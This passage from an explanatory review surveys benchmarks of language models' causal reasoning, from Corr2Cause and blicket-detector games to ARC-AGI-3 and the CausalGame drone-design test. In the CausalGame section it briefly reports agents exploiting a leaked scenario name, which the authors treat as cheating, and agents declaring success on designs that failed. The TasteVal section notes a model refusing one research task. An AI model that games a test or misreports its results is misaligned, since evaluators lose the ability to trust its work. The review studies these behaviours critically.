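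Roy and Parbhoo's experiments don't fill the gap. They built a larger test with 7 to 24 variables, on which a fine-tuned network's accuracy fell from 70% on the smallest graphs to 35% on the largest. But they describe all 18,000 test items as having the answer "no", while an appendix lists between 16% and 46% of items as true at each size. If every answer is "no", a program that always printed "no" would score 100%, compared with 83% for their best system, and the network's accuracy fell only because it answered "yes" more often as the graphs grew.

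In their proposed remedy, an LLM suggests several candidate graphs and then answers small questions, such as whether D would change if someone set A. A separate program uses these answers to make each graph more or less probable. On the original Corr2Cause, GLM-5.1 rose from 34.2 to 93.2 and LLaMA-7B from 26.8 to 72.6, with no further training. The method involves no experiments, despite having "agentic" in its name, and the LLM works out its answers from the same list of correlations as before. If the scores are right, the models already had much of the ability they failed to show when asked directly, and a short program was enough to make use of it.

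### Counterfactuals with a hidden cause

Corr2Cause tests whether a model can work out which causal graphs fit the evidence. Counterfactual questions require it to infer the circumstances of one particular case, change something about them, and work out the consequences. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that most earlier tests skipped the inference by giving the model all the relevant facts, so it only had to work out the consequences of a change.

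One test problem concerns an office lunch. Each catering tray costs $68, less a 14% discount, plus an unknown service fee. Six trays cost $353.88. What would 11 have cost? Six trays cost $350.88 after the discount, so the fees must have added $3, or 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays cost $643.28 after the discount, and $5.50 in fees brings the total to $648.78. In the easier version, which tests intervention, the fee is given.

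Most of the problems use short computer programs. The model reads a program that combines a known input with one or more hidden numbers, sees the output of one run, and has to work out what the output would have been with a different input and the same hidden numbers. Different hidden numbers may fit the original run, so a problem can have several correct answers. The researchers found these answers by running the code, which the models were not allowed to do. The strictest score required a model to list every correct answer and no others.

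OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly perfect when it knew the hidden numbers. Its results were less consistent when it had to infer them.

| Program | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple branches, one hidden number | 26% | 61% | 76% |
| Longer branches, one hidden number | 33% | 59% | 90% |
| Loops, one hidden number | 4% | 47% | 74% |
| Three hidden numbers | 42% | 59% | 42% |

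Vashishtha and colleagues write that reasoning models such as o4-mini "achieve less than half on counterfactual reasoning", but their figures show this only for programs with three hidden numbers. The output of such a program is often compatible with many combinations of those numbers, and a model that can't run the program has to do a lot of arithmetic to find them. An agent with permission to run the program could try the combinations instead.

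The researchers also asked o4-mini to grade the models' written reasoning. Larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 calculated more accurately than smaller ones but did not plan better. However, under the grading instructions, a model that started by trying every possible value of the hidden number got the lowest planning mark. This method is slow but legitimate, so the planning marks probably understate what the models could do.

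The training experiments are better evidence about bottlenecks. Vashishtha and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models to imitate a stronger model's solutions to problems with simple branches. As in Corr2Cause, the models improved greatly on problems like those in training but improved less or not at all on other kinds. The seven-billion-parameter model's score rose from 14% to 59% on simple branches but fell from 3% to 2% on loops.

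They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. The same model reached 68% on simple branches and improved from 18% to 36% on problems with three hidden numbers. It also improved on word problems like the office lunch, although all its training had been on code. It scored only 8% on loops, mostly because of calculation mistakes. The gains are hard to reconcile with the claim that present methods cannot teach counterfactual reasoning, since this kind of reinforcement learning is a present method. They fit better with the modest claim that models learn the skill but don't yet apply it reliably.

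### Stories and open questions

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,145 short passages, mostly from news and Wikipedia, each with three multiple-choice questions with five options. In one example, about a man with a blocked artery, models must say what deprived his heart of blood, what will happen if doctors clear the blockage, and whether less of his heart muscle would have died if doctors had found it sooner.

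| | What caused it? | What if someone intervenes? | What if the past had differed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 78% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 82% | 73% |
| People | 96% | 93% | 91% |

The models nearly matched people at finding causes in a passage but fell well behind on counterfactuals. Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score rose to 77% when it was given a few worked examples first, but it still made about two and a half times as many errors as people did. The human scores come from five undergraduates with a background in language processing, who answered a sample of 100 items.

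The way the test was built probably widened the gap. Li and colleagues wanted questions that a model couldn't answer from memory, so they gave three models, including GPT-5, each pair of events without the passage and asked whether the events were causally linked. They kept only the pairs for which all three answered no. This is a sensible way to prevent recitation, but it also removes cases where a model's background knowledge would have helped, especially GPT-5's. Li and colleagues didn't filter the pairs against the undergraduates' knowledge in the same way.

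Gemini 2.5 Pro, another of the three models that judged the pairs, also wrote the intervention and counterfactual questions and their correct answers, which people then checked and edited. In half of its counterfactual errors, Gemini 3 Flash chose an option containing information that the passage did not support. If a passage says that a procedure restores blood flow, for instance, an option adding that it halves mortality is wrong. Accepting such additions is a serious fault in a doctor's assistant, but it is not quite a failure to understand causes. In about a quarter of the errors, the model chose an option that contradicted the passage or the question, which is closer to a failure of counterfactual reasoning. Highlighting the relevant sentences improved counterfactual scores by 4.6 percentage points, so some of the difficulty lay in finding the evidence.

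Vashishtha and colleagues count a question about a different past as a true counterfactual only if the reasoner has to infer something hidden. Many METER questions may not meet this standard, because the passage is supposed to contain everything needed to answer them.

WhatIfBench, from *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), has 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Nobody knows the answers, so GPT-5.4 graded the explanations. It broke each response into claims, identified the causal links between them, and calculated what proportion of those links the response clearly supported. It also marked the response against a list of requirements for that question, such as staying within the imagined scenario and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two marks.

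GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56.3. The same models scored between 77% and 86% on CounterBench, a test of counterfactuals with definite answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that fluent stories often hide weak causal reasoning. The most common fault in weak responses was a missing or unsupported step between a cause and its supposed effect.

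The tests partly measured how fully a model spells out its argument. The mark for causal links depends on whether the text states each link clearly, not on whether the link is true. The grader was told to be "adversarially strict" and to reject links that were merely plausible, but the models were told only to answer carefully and directly. A brief, sensible answer could lose marks for leaving out what an informed reader would take for granted.

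Wang and colleagues checked the grader against human judges. Its final scores correlated with theirs at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the judges, and a second grader, Claude Sonnet 5, ranked the six models in the same order. This is good evidence that the ranking is meaningful and that GPT-5.5 explains imaginary scenarios better than its rivals. But WhatIfBench can't show how far GPT-5.5 is from human ability, because the published scores are only for models, and historians and engineers might not get 90 from such a strict grader either.

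### Models that follow the rules more closely than people

People also make systematic mistakes in causal reasoning. Suppose 10% of cars have a flat battery and, independently, 10% have an empty tank, and either problem stops a car from starting. If a car won't start, the chance that its battery is flat rises from 10% to 53%. If the driver then finds the tank is empty, the chance drops back to 10%, because the empty tank already accounts for the failure. Psychologists call this explaining away.

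*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) describes two ways people depart from these rules. They explain away too weakly, so they remain too suspicious of the battery after finding the empty tank. They also commit Markov violations, such as treating an empty tank as a sign of a flat battery before they know whether the car starts, even though the two are then independent.

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 LLMs and a matched group of people 11 judgement tasks with this structure of two causes and one effect. Most of the LLMs did not show the two human biases. They followed the rules more strictly than people did, and a model with few parameters described their judgements well. The researchers also replaced meaningful content with abstract terms and added irrelevant text. Many of the LLMs were more resistant to these changes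 when they wrote out their reasoning.

This result counts against a simple version of the parrot argument, because a model that merely imitated how people talk about causes should have picked up their biases too. It also shows that a model can fall short of an ideal standard and still do better than the people it might replace, which researchers can't learn from a test without human scores. However, the tasks had only three variables and a causal structure that the researchers had fixed in advance.

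Dettki and colleagues suggest that people depart from the rules because they allow for causes that nobody has mentioned. This can be reasonable. For example, an owner who neglects a car may let both the battery and the fuel run out, so an empty tank is a sign of a flat battery. They warn that the models' stricter reasoning may break down when uncertainty is part of the problem, as it often is outside a test. Corr2Cause can't reveal this weakness, because every item describes a closed system.

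## Finding a hidden rule by experiment

In written tests such as Corr2Cause, all the evidence is in the question. A scientist also has to decide what evidence to collect. Since 2000, psychologists have studied this skill with the blicket detector, a toy machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Blickets look like the other objects, so the only way to find them is to put things on the machine and watch.

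The machine follows one of two rules. Under the "any" rule, a single blicket is enough to activate it, while under the "all" rule, every blicket must be on the machine at once. The learner has to work out which objects are blickets and which rule applies.

Children sometimes do better at this than adults. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which learners first see a machine light up only when two particular objects are on it together. They then see the same machine with three new objects. Neither A nor B turns on the light alone, but A and C together do. Nobody tries C alone. If the rule is still "all", A and C are both blickets, but if it is "any", only C is. Four-year-olds tend to conclude that A is a blicket, as the earlier demonstration suggests. Adults tend to conclude that it isn't, apparently because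 they expect one cause to be enough.

The learners in that experiment couldn't choose the tests. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues suspected that adults would do better if they could choose them (*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, 2026).

### How much a test can reveal

If a learner knows that two of four objects are blickets, the six possible pairs and two possible rules make 12 hypotheses. The information a test provides, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the number of hypotheses before the test to the number left after it, so a test that halves the number provides 1 bit.

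If the learner puts A and B on the machine together, the "any" rule predicts a light for five of the six possible pairs of blickets, all except C and D. The "all" rule predicts a light only if the blickets are A and B. A light therefore leaves 5 + 1 = 6 hypotheses, and no light leaves the other 6, so the test provides 1 bit either way.

If the learner tests A alone, the machine lights up only if the rule is "any" and the pair is one of the three that include A. A light leaves those 3 hypotheses, a gain of 2 bits, and no light leaves the other 9, a gain of 0.415 bits. If all 12 hypotheses are equally likely, the expected gain is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415, or about 0.81 bits.

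Testing a single object is only slightly worse as a first test, but a learner who keeps doing so will do much better if the rule is "any" than if it is "all". Four such tests identify both blickets under "any", while under "all" the machine stays dark four times and six pairs remain possible.

With the right tests, an "all" rule is no harder to prove than an "any" rule. Three tests prove an "all" rule if A and B light the machine together and neither does so alone. Three tests also prove an "any" rule if A lights the machine, B lights it, and C and D together don't. These tests are conclusive even for a learner who doesn't know how many blickets there are. Samiei and colleagues did not tell participants the number, so participants had 32 hypotheses to consider, one for each of the 16 possible sets of objects under each rule.

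### Models that miss the "all" rule

GX-Chen and colleagues turned the blicket detector into a text game. The model puts one object on the machine or takes one off, reads whether the light is on, and repeats this for up to 32 moves. It then has to identify the blickets. The researchers tested several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in games with four or eight objects, two of which were always blickets.

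Models usually found the blickets under the "any" rule but often missed them under the "all" rule, especially with eight objects. A program that always chose the move with the highest expected information gain solved every game, and with eight objects it took fewer moves on average under "all" (12.7) than under "any" (14.6), so the "all" games were not inherently harder.

The models' choice of tests was part of the problem. Eight objects and two rules allow 512 hypotheses. GPT-4o ended an average "any" game with one or two of these left, but an average "all" game with about 40. DeepSeek-R1 left about 65 in "all" games, roughly as many as a program that moved objects at random. The comparison with random play is a little unfair because the random program used all 32 moves and GPT-4o typically stopped after about 19, although stopping with 40 hypotheses left is itself a mistake.

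The models also drew wrong conclusions from good evidence. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave them the ideal program's records, every model did better on the "all" games, but only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score. In one of its own games, GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that an object had lit the machine by itself when it had not, and so attributed the effect to a single blicket.

The researchers suggest that models picked up this bias from text written by adults. To correct it, they had the models list many different hypotheses, treat them as equally likely, and choose moves that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses, the models explored better and did as well on "all" games as on "any" games. This method did not change the models' weights, so the models could already reason about "all" rules but had mostly failed to consider them.

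### Adults and models with the same machine

Samiei and colleagues recruited 306 adults and divided them into three groups of 102. One group chose its own tests on a machine with four objects, two of which were active. Half of each group faced an "all" rule and half an "any" rule, and participants learned what the two possible rules were only after testing. The researchers also gave each of six language models 24 trials with each rule. An answer was fully correct only if it named the right objects and the right rule.

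| | "All" rule solved | "Any" rule solved | Average tests in solved "all" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8.0 |
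| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 12.0 |

Most of the models had the same weakness that GX-Chen and colleagues found, but GPT-5 solved a larger share of trials than the adults did under both rules. Samiei and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models "still lag behind the top-performing human explorers" on "all" rules. For their "top human" group, they selected six people per rule because their answers were completely correct, so the group was bound to score 100%. A group made up of GPT-5's 22 successful trials would also score 100%. Each person also solved only one problem, so a perfect score doesn't show that these six were better than the other 28 who got it right.

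The top group needed fewer tests than GPT-5 under the "all" rule, 8.5 on average compared with 10.4. But the average for all the adults who solved it was 11.2, so GPT-5 needed slightly fewer tests than a typical adult who found the rule.

The other two groups of adults show how much people gain from running their own tests. Each member of one group watched a person in the first group run tests and saw the same results. Under the "all" rule, 45% of these observers identified the right objects, compared with 69% of the people they watched. Members of the remaining group proposed their own tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12% identified the right objects. Like the experiment with kittens in a carousel, this suggests that feedback from one's own actions matters, at least for people. Models may depend on it less, since GX-Chen and colleagues' models learned more from the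 ideal program's records than from GPT-4o's. Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned how to experiment from records of someone else's experiments.

### Using an old lesson in a new room

A scientist who has understood one mechanism should be quicker to understand another that works the same way. Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Before Generalizing*, tested this with OpenLock, a virtual room with seven levers and a locked door. In each attempt, the player pushes two levers and then tries the door. The player has 30 attempts to find all three combinations that open it. In some rooms, one lever releases three others, any of which unlocks the door. In others, any of three levers releases a fourth, which unlocks the door.

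The researchers compared four models with 80 people from a 2018 experiment. The people found all three combinations 65% of the time and made 20.7 attempts on average. Gemini 3 Flash always succeeded when it received text descriptions of the room, and needed an average of 9.1 attempts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each averaged just under 16 attempts. With images alone, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 100% to 39% in one kind of room and from 67% to 10% in the other. Gemini succeeded every time with images too.

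Xiang and colleagues then gave the models the three solutions to an earlier room that had the same structure but a different arrangement of levers. People with experience of such a room needed 33% fewer attempts in a new one. Gemini needed 19% fewer, and the other models showed no statistically significant change. People also found their first solution in 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0, while no model found its first solution significantly faster. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the gap "is not a matter of scale or data" and that models lack the portable causal knowledge people have.

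This conclusion is too strong. A player who knows the structure still can't know which levers to try first in a rearranged room. The knowledge helps most after the first success, when the player can use it to decide whether to keep the first lever and vary the second, or the other way round. Gemini improved at that stage, from 3.3 attempts for the second solution to 1.1, close to the minimum of one. The people may have found their first solution faster partly because they had practised. In the OpenLock procedure that *Theory-based Causal Transfer* (2019) describes, learners work through training rooms before the new one, but the models had only read a list of solutions. The results for GPT-5.2 are better evidence of a weakness, since it used slightly more attempts after reading the solutions than without them.

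### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a much harder test of the same kind. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and offers a few actions, without instructions or a stated goal. The player has to work out which cells form objects, what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same mechanisms in harder puzzles. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games and two sets of 55 that the organisers keep private, so a model can't have memorised solutions to the private games.

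The score measures how few actions a player needs compared with people who are new to the game. In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test's technical report, a level takes a person 10 actions and an AI agent 100, so the agent scores (10/100)², or 1%. A player who matches the human standard scores 100% by definition. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, set that standard by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. This excludes people who gave up on a level, so the standard is somewhat higher than an average person's performance.

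Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best model scored 0.51% on one of ARC-AGI-3's held-out sets when the test came out in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

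Scores depend heavily on what a model can remember between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in the alternative setup, which also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The table gives scores from the standard setup, taken from ARC Prize and *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), along with the highest scores ARC Prize had published by late November.

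| | Standard setup | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 65.1% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6. Much of what looked like an inability to discover rules was therefore a problem of memory, the weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues had stressed. Zeng and colleagues also raised scores, using software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games without this software and 95% with it, although the researchers replayed games that had gone badly and kept the better score.

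These results refute the impossibility claim for this kind of causal discovery. Some models built with present methods, and without a physical body, work out the rules of unfamiliar games by acting in them, using fewer actions than most people. The more modest claim also looks weak here, since the best score rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months.

Cost is still an obstacle. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Cheaper systems score somewhat lower. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, which required entries to run offline, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the competition's public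 leaderboard, using an open model on a single graphics card. The agent tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and those it has ruled out.

### Noise, changing rules and expensive tests

Blicket machines and ARC-AGI-3 games are much simpler settings for experiments than a laboratory. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed goals and are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Each test takes a moment and a mistake wastes only a few actions, whereas a drug trial can take years and harm patients. Someone who can place every object on a blicket machine by hand also doesn't have to worry about hidden confounders, which can mislead an experimenter who controls only some of the causes.

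Two of these simplifications are easy to remove from the blicket test. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), Alderete, Benthall and colleagues first gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ordinary version and told it that the rule was either "any" or "all". Sonnet solved every game. When they made the machine unreliable, so that the right objects lit it only 70% of the time, Sonnet was right in about three-quarters of games.

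In another version, the rule changed without warning after the machine had lit up three times. Sonnet still gave the right answer in 96 of 110 games. In 12 of the 14 failures, it answered right after the change, before any test could have revealed it. When the new rule required three objects at once, Sonnet was right in only 80% of the games where it had seen evidence of the change. Alderete and colleagues didn't test people on these versions, and Sonnet 4.5 is much older than the models that now lead on ARC-AGI-3.

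## Designing experiments when the evidence misleads

In the blicket experiments, learners who ran tests saw the result of each one. Scientists often have to work from records with missing results, which can mislead them. During the Second World War, analysts were tempted to armour bombers where the returning planes had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that planes hit in other places had not returned. The analysts' records suffered from selection bias, which arises when the outcome under study affects which cases are recorded.

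*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents fall for this kind of trap, using 30 LLMs and 14 scenarios. It concluded that none of the LLMs showed reliable causal thinking.

### A game about drones

The agent designs drones that must cross a hostile canyon. It sets an armour value for each of seven parts: engine, wing, body, cockpit, antenna, camera and gun. In most scenarios it starts with an archive of earlier flights. It can then test up to 200 drones in at most ten batches. After each batch it learns how many drones survived, but can inspect the damage only on the survivors. Finally, it commits to one design and explains its choice in a short report. It wins if at least 75% of 1,000 drones with that design survive the crossing, or 55% in one especially noisy scenario.

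In the antenna trap, a working antenna gives off a signal that helps the enemy find the drone. Storms can wreck the antenna, which makes the drone much harder to detect. Suppose storms wreck the antennas of 50 out of 100 drones. Of those 50, 45 survive, while only 10 of the other 50 do, so losing the antenna raises survival from 20% to 90%. But because 45 of the 55 survivors have wrecked antennas, someone who sees only the survivors may decide that the antenna is a weak point and needs more armour.

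The game calculates the antenna's remaining health as

h = max(0, 50 − d + min(3.5a, 0.8d))

where d is the storm damage and a is the antenna's armour. A working antenna adds 0.75 × h/50 to the chance of detection. If a storm does 60 points of damage, an antenna with no armour fails, and the chance of detection falls to 30% of its usual level. With armour of 10, the antenna keeps 25 points of health and the chance of detection rises by 37.5 percentage points. With armour of 20, it keeps 38 points and the chance rises by 57. The best setting is therefore zero, which Chen and colleagues calculate should let about 82% of drones survive.

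An agent can escape this trap by experimenting, because it learns how many of its own drones are lost. On the project's website, Chen and colleagues compare two runs. One agent first flew the standard design again. Every drone in the archive had survived, but only 40% of the new batch did, so the agent had reason to distrust the archive. It then removed the antenna's armour, and 85% of the next batch survived. In the final test, 92.6% of its 1,000 drones survived. The other agent assumed that armour protects the antenna and never tried an armour value below 20. Its best batch, with a value of 40, had a 60% survival rate, but only 34.4% of its final fleet survived.

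Seven other scenarios hide a confounder. They are based on a mistake by William Farr, who saw that fewer people died of cholera on higher ground in 1850s London and concluded that altitude protected them. The real cause was contaminated water lower down. In the game, low-flying drones fail more often, so a better engine looks like the answer. The failures actually come from radio interference that happens to be strongest in the low zones, and the fix is shielding and a signal filter.

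### What the survival rates show

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival rate, 68.0%, but its results varied widely between scenarios. Chen and colleagues put the highest possible rate at between 78% and 85%, depending on the scenario.

| Scenarios | Needed to win | Claude Opus 4.5 | All 30 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna trap (6 versions) | 75% | 79% | 72% |
| Radio interference (6 versions) | 75% | 70% | 63% |
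| Radio interference, conditions change | 75% | 31% | 33% |
| Noisy weather, conditions change | 55% | 27% | 25% |

In the last two rows, conditions change between the experiments and the final flight. In the weather scenario, for example, storms occur on 70% of the experimental flights but only 30% of the final ones, which reverses the best choice of armour. The game instructions that Chen and colleagues print contain no warning of this, and an agent can't discover a future change by experimenting beforehand. Chen and colleagues describe one agent that foresaw a change, but it had read about the change in a scenario name that the software leaked. On the other 12 scenarios, Opus 4.5 averaged 74.4%, just short of the winning threshold.

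Scores can also exceed the calculated optima. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 92.6% on one version of the antenna trap. In four of the six standard interference scenarios, a program that ran no experiments and gave every part the maximum armour won with about 78%. The models' lower scores there reflect poorly on them, but the program's result also shows that a player could win without discovering the interference.

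Selection bias hurt the models' performance. When Chen and colleagues gave them a balanced sample of earlier flights, average survival on the basic versions of the two traps rose from 63.8% to 72.5%, closing about half the gap to the calculated optima. The models also did about four points better with no archive of earlier flights than with the misleading one, so they relied on it too much.

Chance accounts for some of the remaining failures. Ten equal batches would contain 20 drones each. If a design's true survival rate is 60%, the result from one such batch will typically be off by about 11 points, so an agent can easily mistake a lucky batch for a better design. In about a tenth of antenna-trap sessions, the agent tried a good low setting for the antenna and then submitted a much higher one. Chen and colleagues also count it as a failure when an agent tries only one or two values for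 some part, which happened in 74% of sessions. But an experimenter with ten batches and seven parts has good reason to hold some parts constant.

### Marking the explanations

A design can succeed by luck, so Chen and colleagues also had three AI models score each agent's explanation. Causal reasoning counts for 11 of the 16 points, with five for identifying the true mechanism, four for naming the misleading correlation and explaining why it is false, and two for giving a detailed causal chain with a testable prediction. According to the paper's abstract, only 5% to 7% of sessions received credit for causal reasoning. The figure is slightly higher in the paper's analysis of the judges, where 87% to 92% of sessions scored zero on these criteria.

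The marking has at least one fault. The judges were supposed to compare each explanation with a description of the true mechanism. In one of the three sessions whose marks Chen and colleagues print, the judge gave zero for causal reasoning because it had not received that description. They don't report how often this happened. The three judges agreed moderately well on causal reasoning, but they would also have agreed on a zero if none of them had the description. The printed game instructions also omit the requirement to name the false lead, so an agent that avoided the false lead could lose four points for not mentioning it.

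Even with these marks, agents that understood the mechanism better tended to produce better designs in the antenna trap. The average mark for identifying the mechanism was 0.05 out of 1 among the worst designs and 0.42 among the best. When 75% to 85% of an agent's drones had survived in its experiments, designs from agents with a correct causal account did 3 points better in the final test than in the experiments. The other designs did 4.5 points worse, as expected of designs that had been lucky in the experiments.

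### Do frontier models lack causal thinking?

*Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that led the project, gives as its first conclusion that frontier LLMs "broadly lack causal thinking capability". The results support a weaker claim, that the models tested were unreliable. In some runs, the model did what a good scientist would do. In one, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, found that extra armour made survival worse, inferred that the antenna was attracting attacks, tested an armour value of zero and won with 82.5%. In a version of the game where models write code instead of calling tools one by one, Qwen3.7 Max averaged above the winning threshold in 8 of the 14 scenarios.

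The leaked scenario names also suggest that the models could often act on the right idea once they had it, much as they could find an "all" rule on the blicket machine after listing it as a possibility. Before Chen and colleagues fixed the leak, agents that repeated the scenario's name in their reports did 18.5 points better, on average, than they did once the name was hidden. A name containing the words "antenna trap" is a large hint, and Chen and colleagues reasonably treat its use as cheating.

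Chen and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows how the models compare with human scientists. Farr, a professional statistician, fell for the original version of one of these traps, so most scientists might not score above 75%.

Scores on CausalGame correlate only weakly with scores on other tests. Across models, the correlation is below 0.35 for tests of coding, difficult exam questions and tool use, and highest, at 0.48, for a test of factual reliability. Chen and colleagues infer that causal thinking is a largely separate ability. Random variation was large, though, and would also weaken the correlations. Each model played each scenario only three times, and the results of Qwen3.7 Max on the basic antenna trap had a standard deviation of 29 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro led an earlier leaderboard with 70.9% but scored 64.6% in the paper. The scores aren't just noise, since results from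 the two versions of the game correlate at 0.65.

The models tested are also old by the standards of December 2026. The newest in the published results are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.2, with no scores for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or any Gemini 4 model. Newer models might do much better, but the CausalGame results give only mixed evidence of progress. GPT-5.5 scored almost ten points higher than GPT-5.2, while Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than Opus 4.5. Extra reasoning made no consistent difference. Better software raised the average of five models from 60.5% to 67.4%.

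### Checking a theory against the evidence

In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how agents go wrong. The agents study imaginary crystals with properties such as radiation, temperature and conductivity. Each puzzle has a new, randomly generated set of equations connecting the properties, so the agent can't have read the answer. The agent gets earlier measurements and runs experiments on one crystal. It then has to predict the resonance frequency of another crystal that obeys the same equations, and state which properties affect which.

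GPT-5.2 often predicted the frequency correctly without getting the causes right. In puzzles with six variables and no experiments, it was right about the frequency 92% of the time, but its causal graphs had so many missing or false arrows that their F1 score was 0.47 out of 1. When it could also run experiments, its graph score rose to 0.80 and its accuracy was 80%.

Yang and colleagues see this as a gap between prediction and understanding. Pearl's hierarchy suggests that some gap is unavoidable. The agent can see all the other properties of the second crystal, so predicting its frequency is a level-one question. If the frequency is always 3 plus twice the conductivity, the agent can predict it without knowing whether radiation affects temperature or temperature affects radiation. Earlier measurements alone may not settle the direction, so it isn't surprising that experiments improved the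 graphs.

Premature stopping is a clearer weakness. Agents left about half of their permitted experiments unused, whether they succeeded or failed. The theories that successful agents committed to matched 90.8% of the data they had collected, compared with only 45.6% for unsuccessful agents. Yang and colleagues therefore added a step in which the agent checks its theory against its evidence before answering, which raised accuracy from 48% to 60% on puzzles with four variables.

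The model in that experiment was apparently GPT-5 mini. If it attempted all 50 four-variable puzzles, the check produced six more correct answers, which could be partly luck. The result still makes sense, because an agent that notices a mismatch can use its remaining experiments. *Can an LLM agent discover a causal law*, a summary for general readers, argues that the problem is largely one of behaviour and that better software around the model can address it. If so, it is a poor candidate for a bottleneck. But GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 64% on puzzles with seven variables, and a reminder to check may not be enough when the theory is hard to find.

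Sometimes the right response to the evidence is to give no answer, as it would be for the sleep diarist if she had never recorded her worries. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) includes such cases in a test of AI agents that analyse data. The agent receives a story and a set of imperfect observations from a randomly generated causal model, and usually has to write code to analyse them. The questions cover all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. When the causal graph doesn't determine the answer, the agent gets credit only for declining to give one.

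A confident mistake can be worse than no answer. In 39 CausalGame sessions, agents declared success for designs that scored clearly below the winning threshold. GLM-4.7 wrote that its mission was complete before it saw the final result, which was 50.1%.

### Research with a clear score

Models look much better on a different kind of test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well they choose experiments in AI research, which is open-ended work that skilled people do for a living. Its eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models and modelling human preferences. The tasks are secret, but the paper describes an unused one in which the researcher must select 500 million tokens (fragments of text) from a pool of five billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts new text as well as possible.

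The model under test acts only as the researcher. It describes an experiment, a separate AI coder (always Claude Opus 4.8) runs it and reports the results, and the model then decides what to try next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for training AI. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coder and limits but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and their best attempt became the standard for comparison.

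The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the best expert needs to reach a score divided by the time the model needs. If the expert takes all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model takes 40 hours to reach a score that the expert passed after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine these ratios across tasks with a geometric mean, so a model that is twice as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another averages 1.

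Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task barely changes the result. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, mostly because of the experts' pay. Its advantage was mainly speed, since its final improvement over a deliberately weak starting solution was only 1.14 times that of the best experts.

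Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. They are more confident in this trend than in the figure for any one model because the tasks differ so much.

### Why both results may be real

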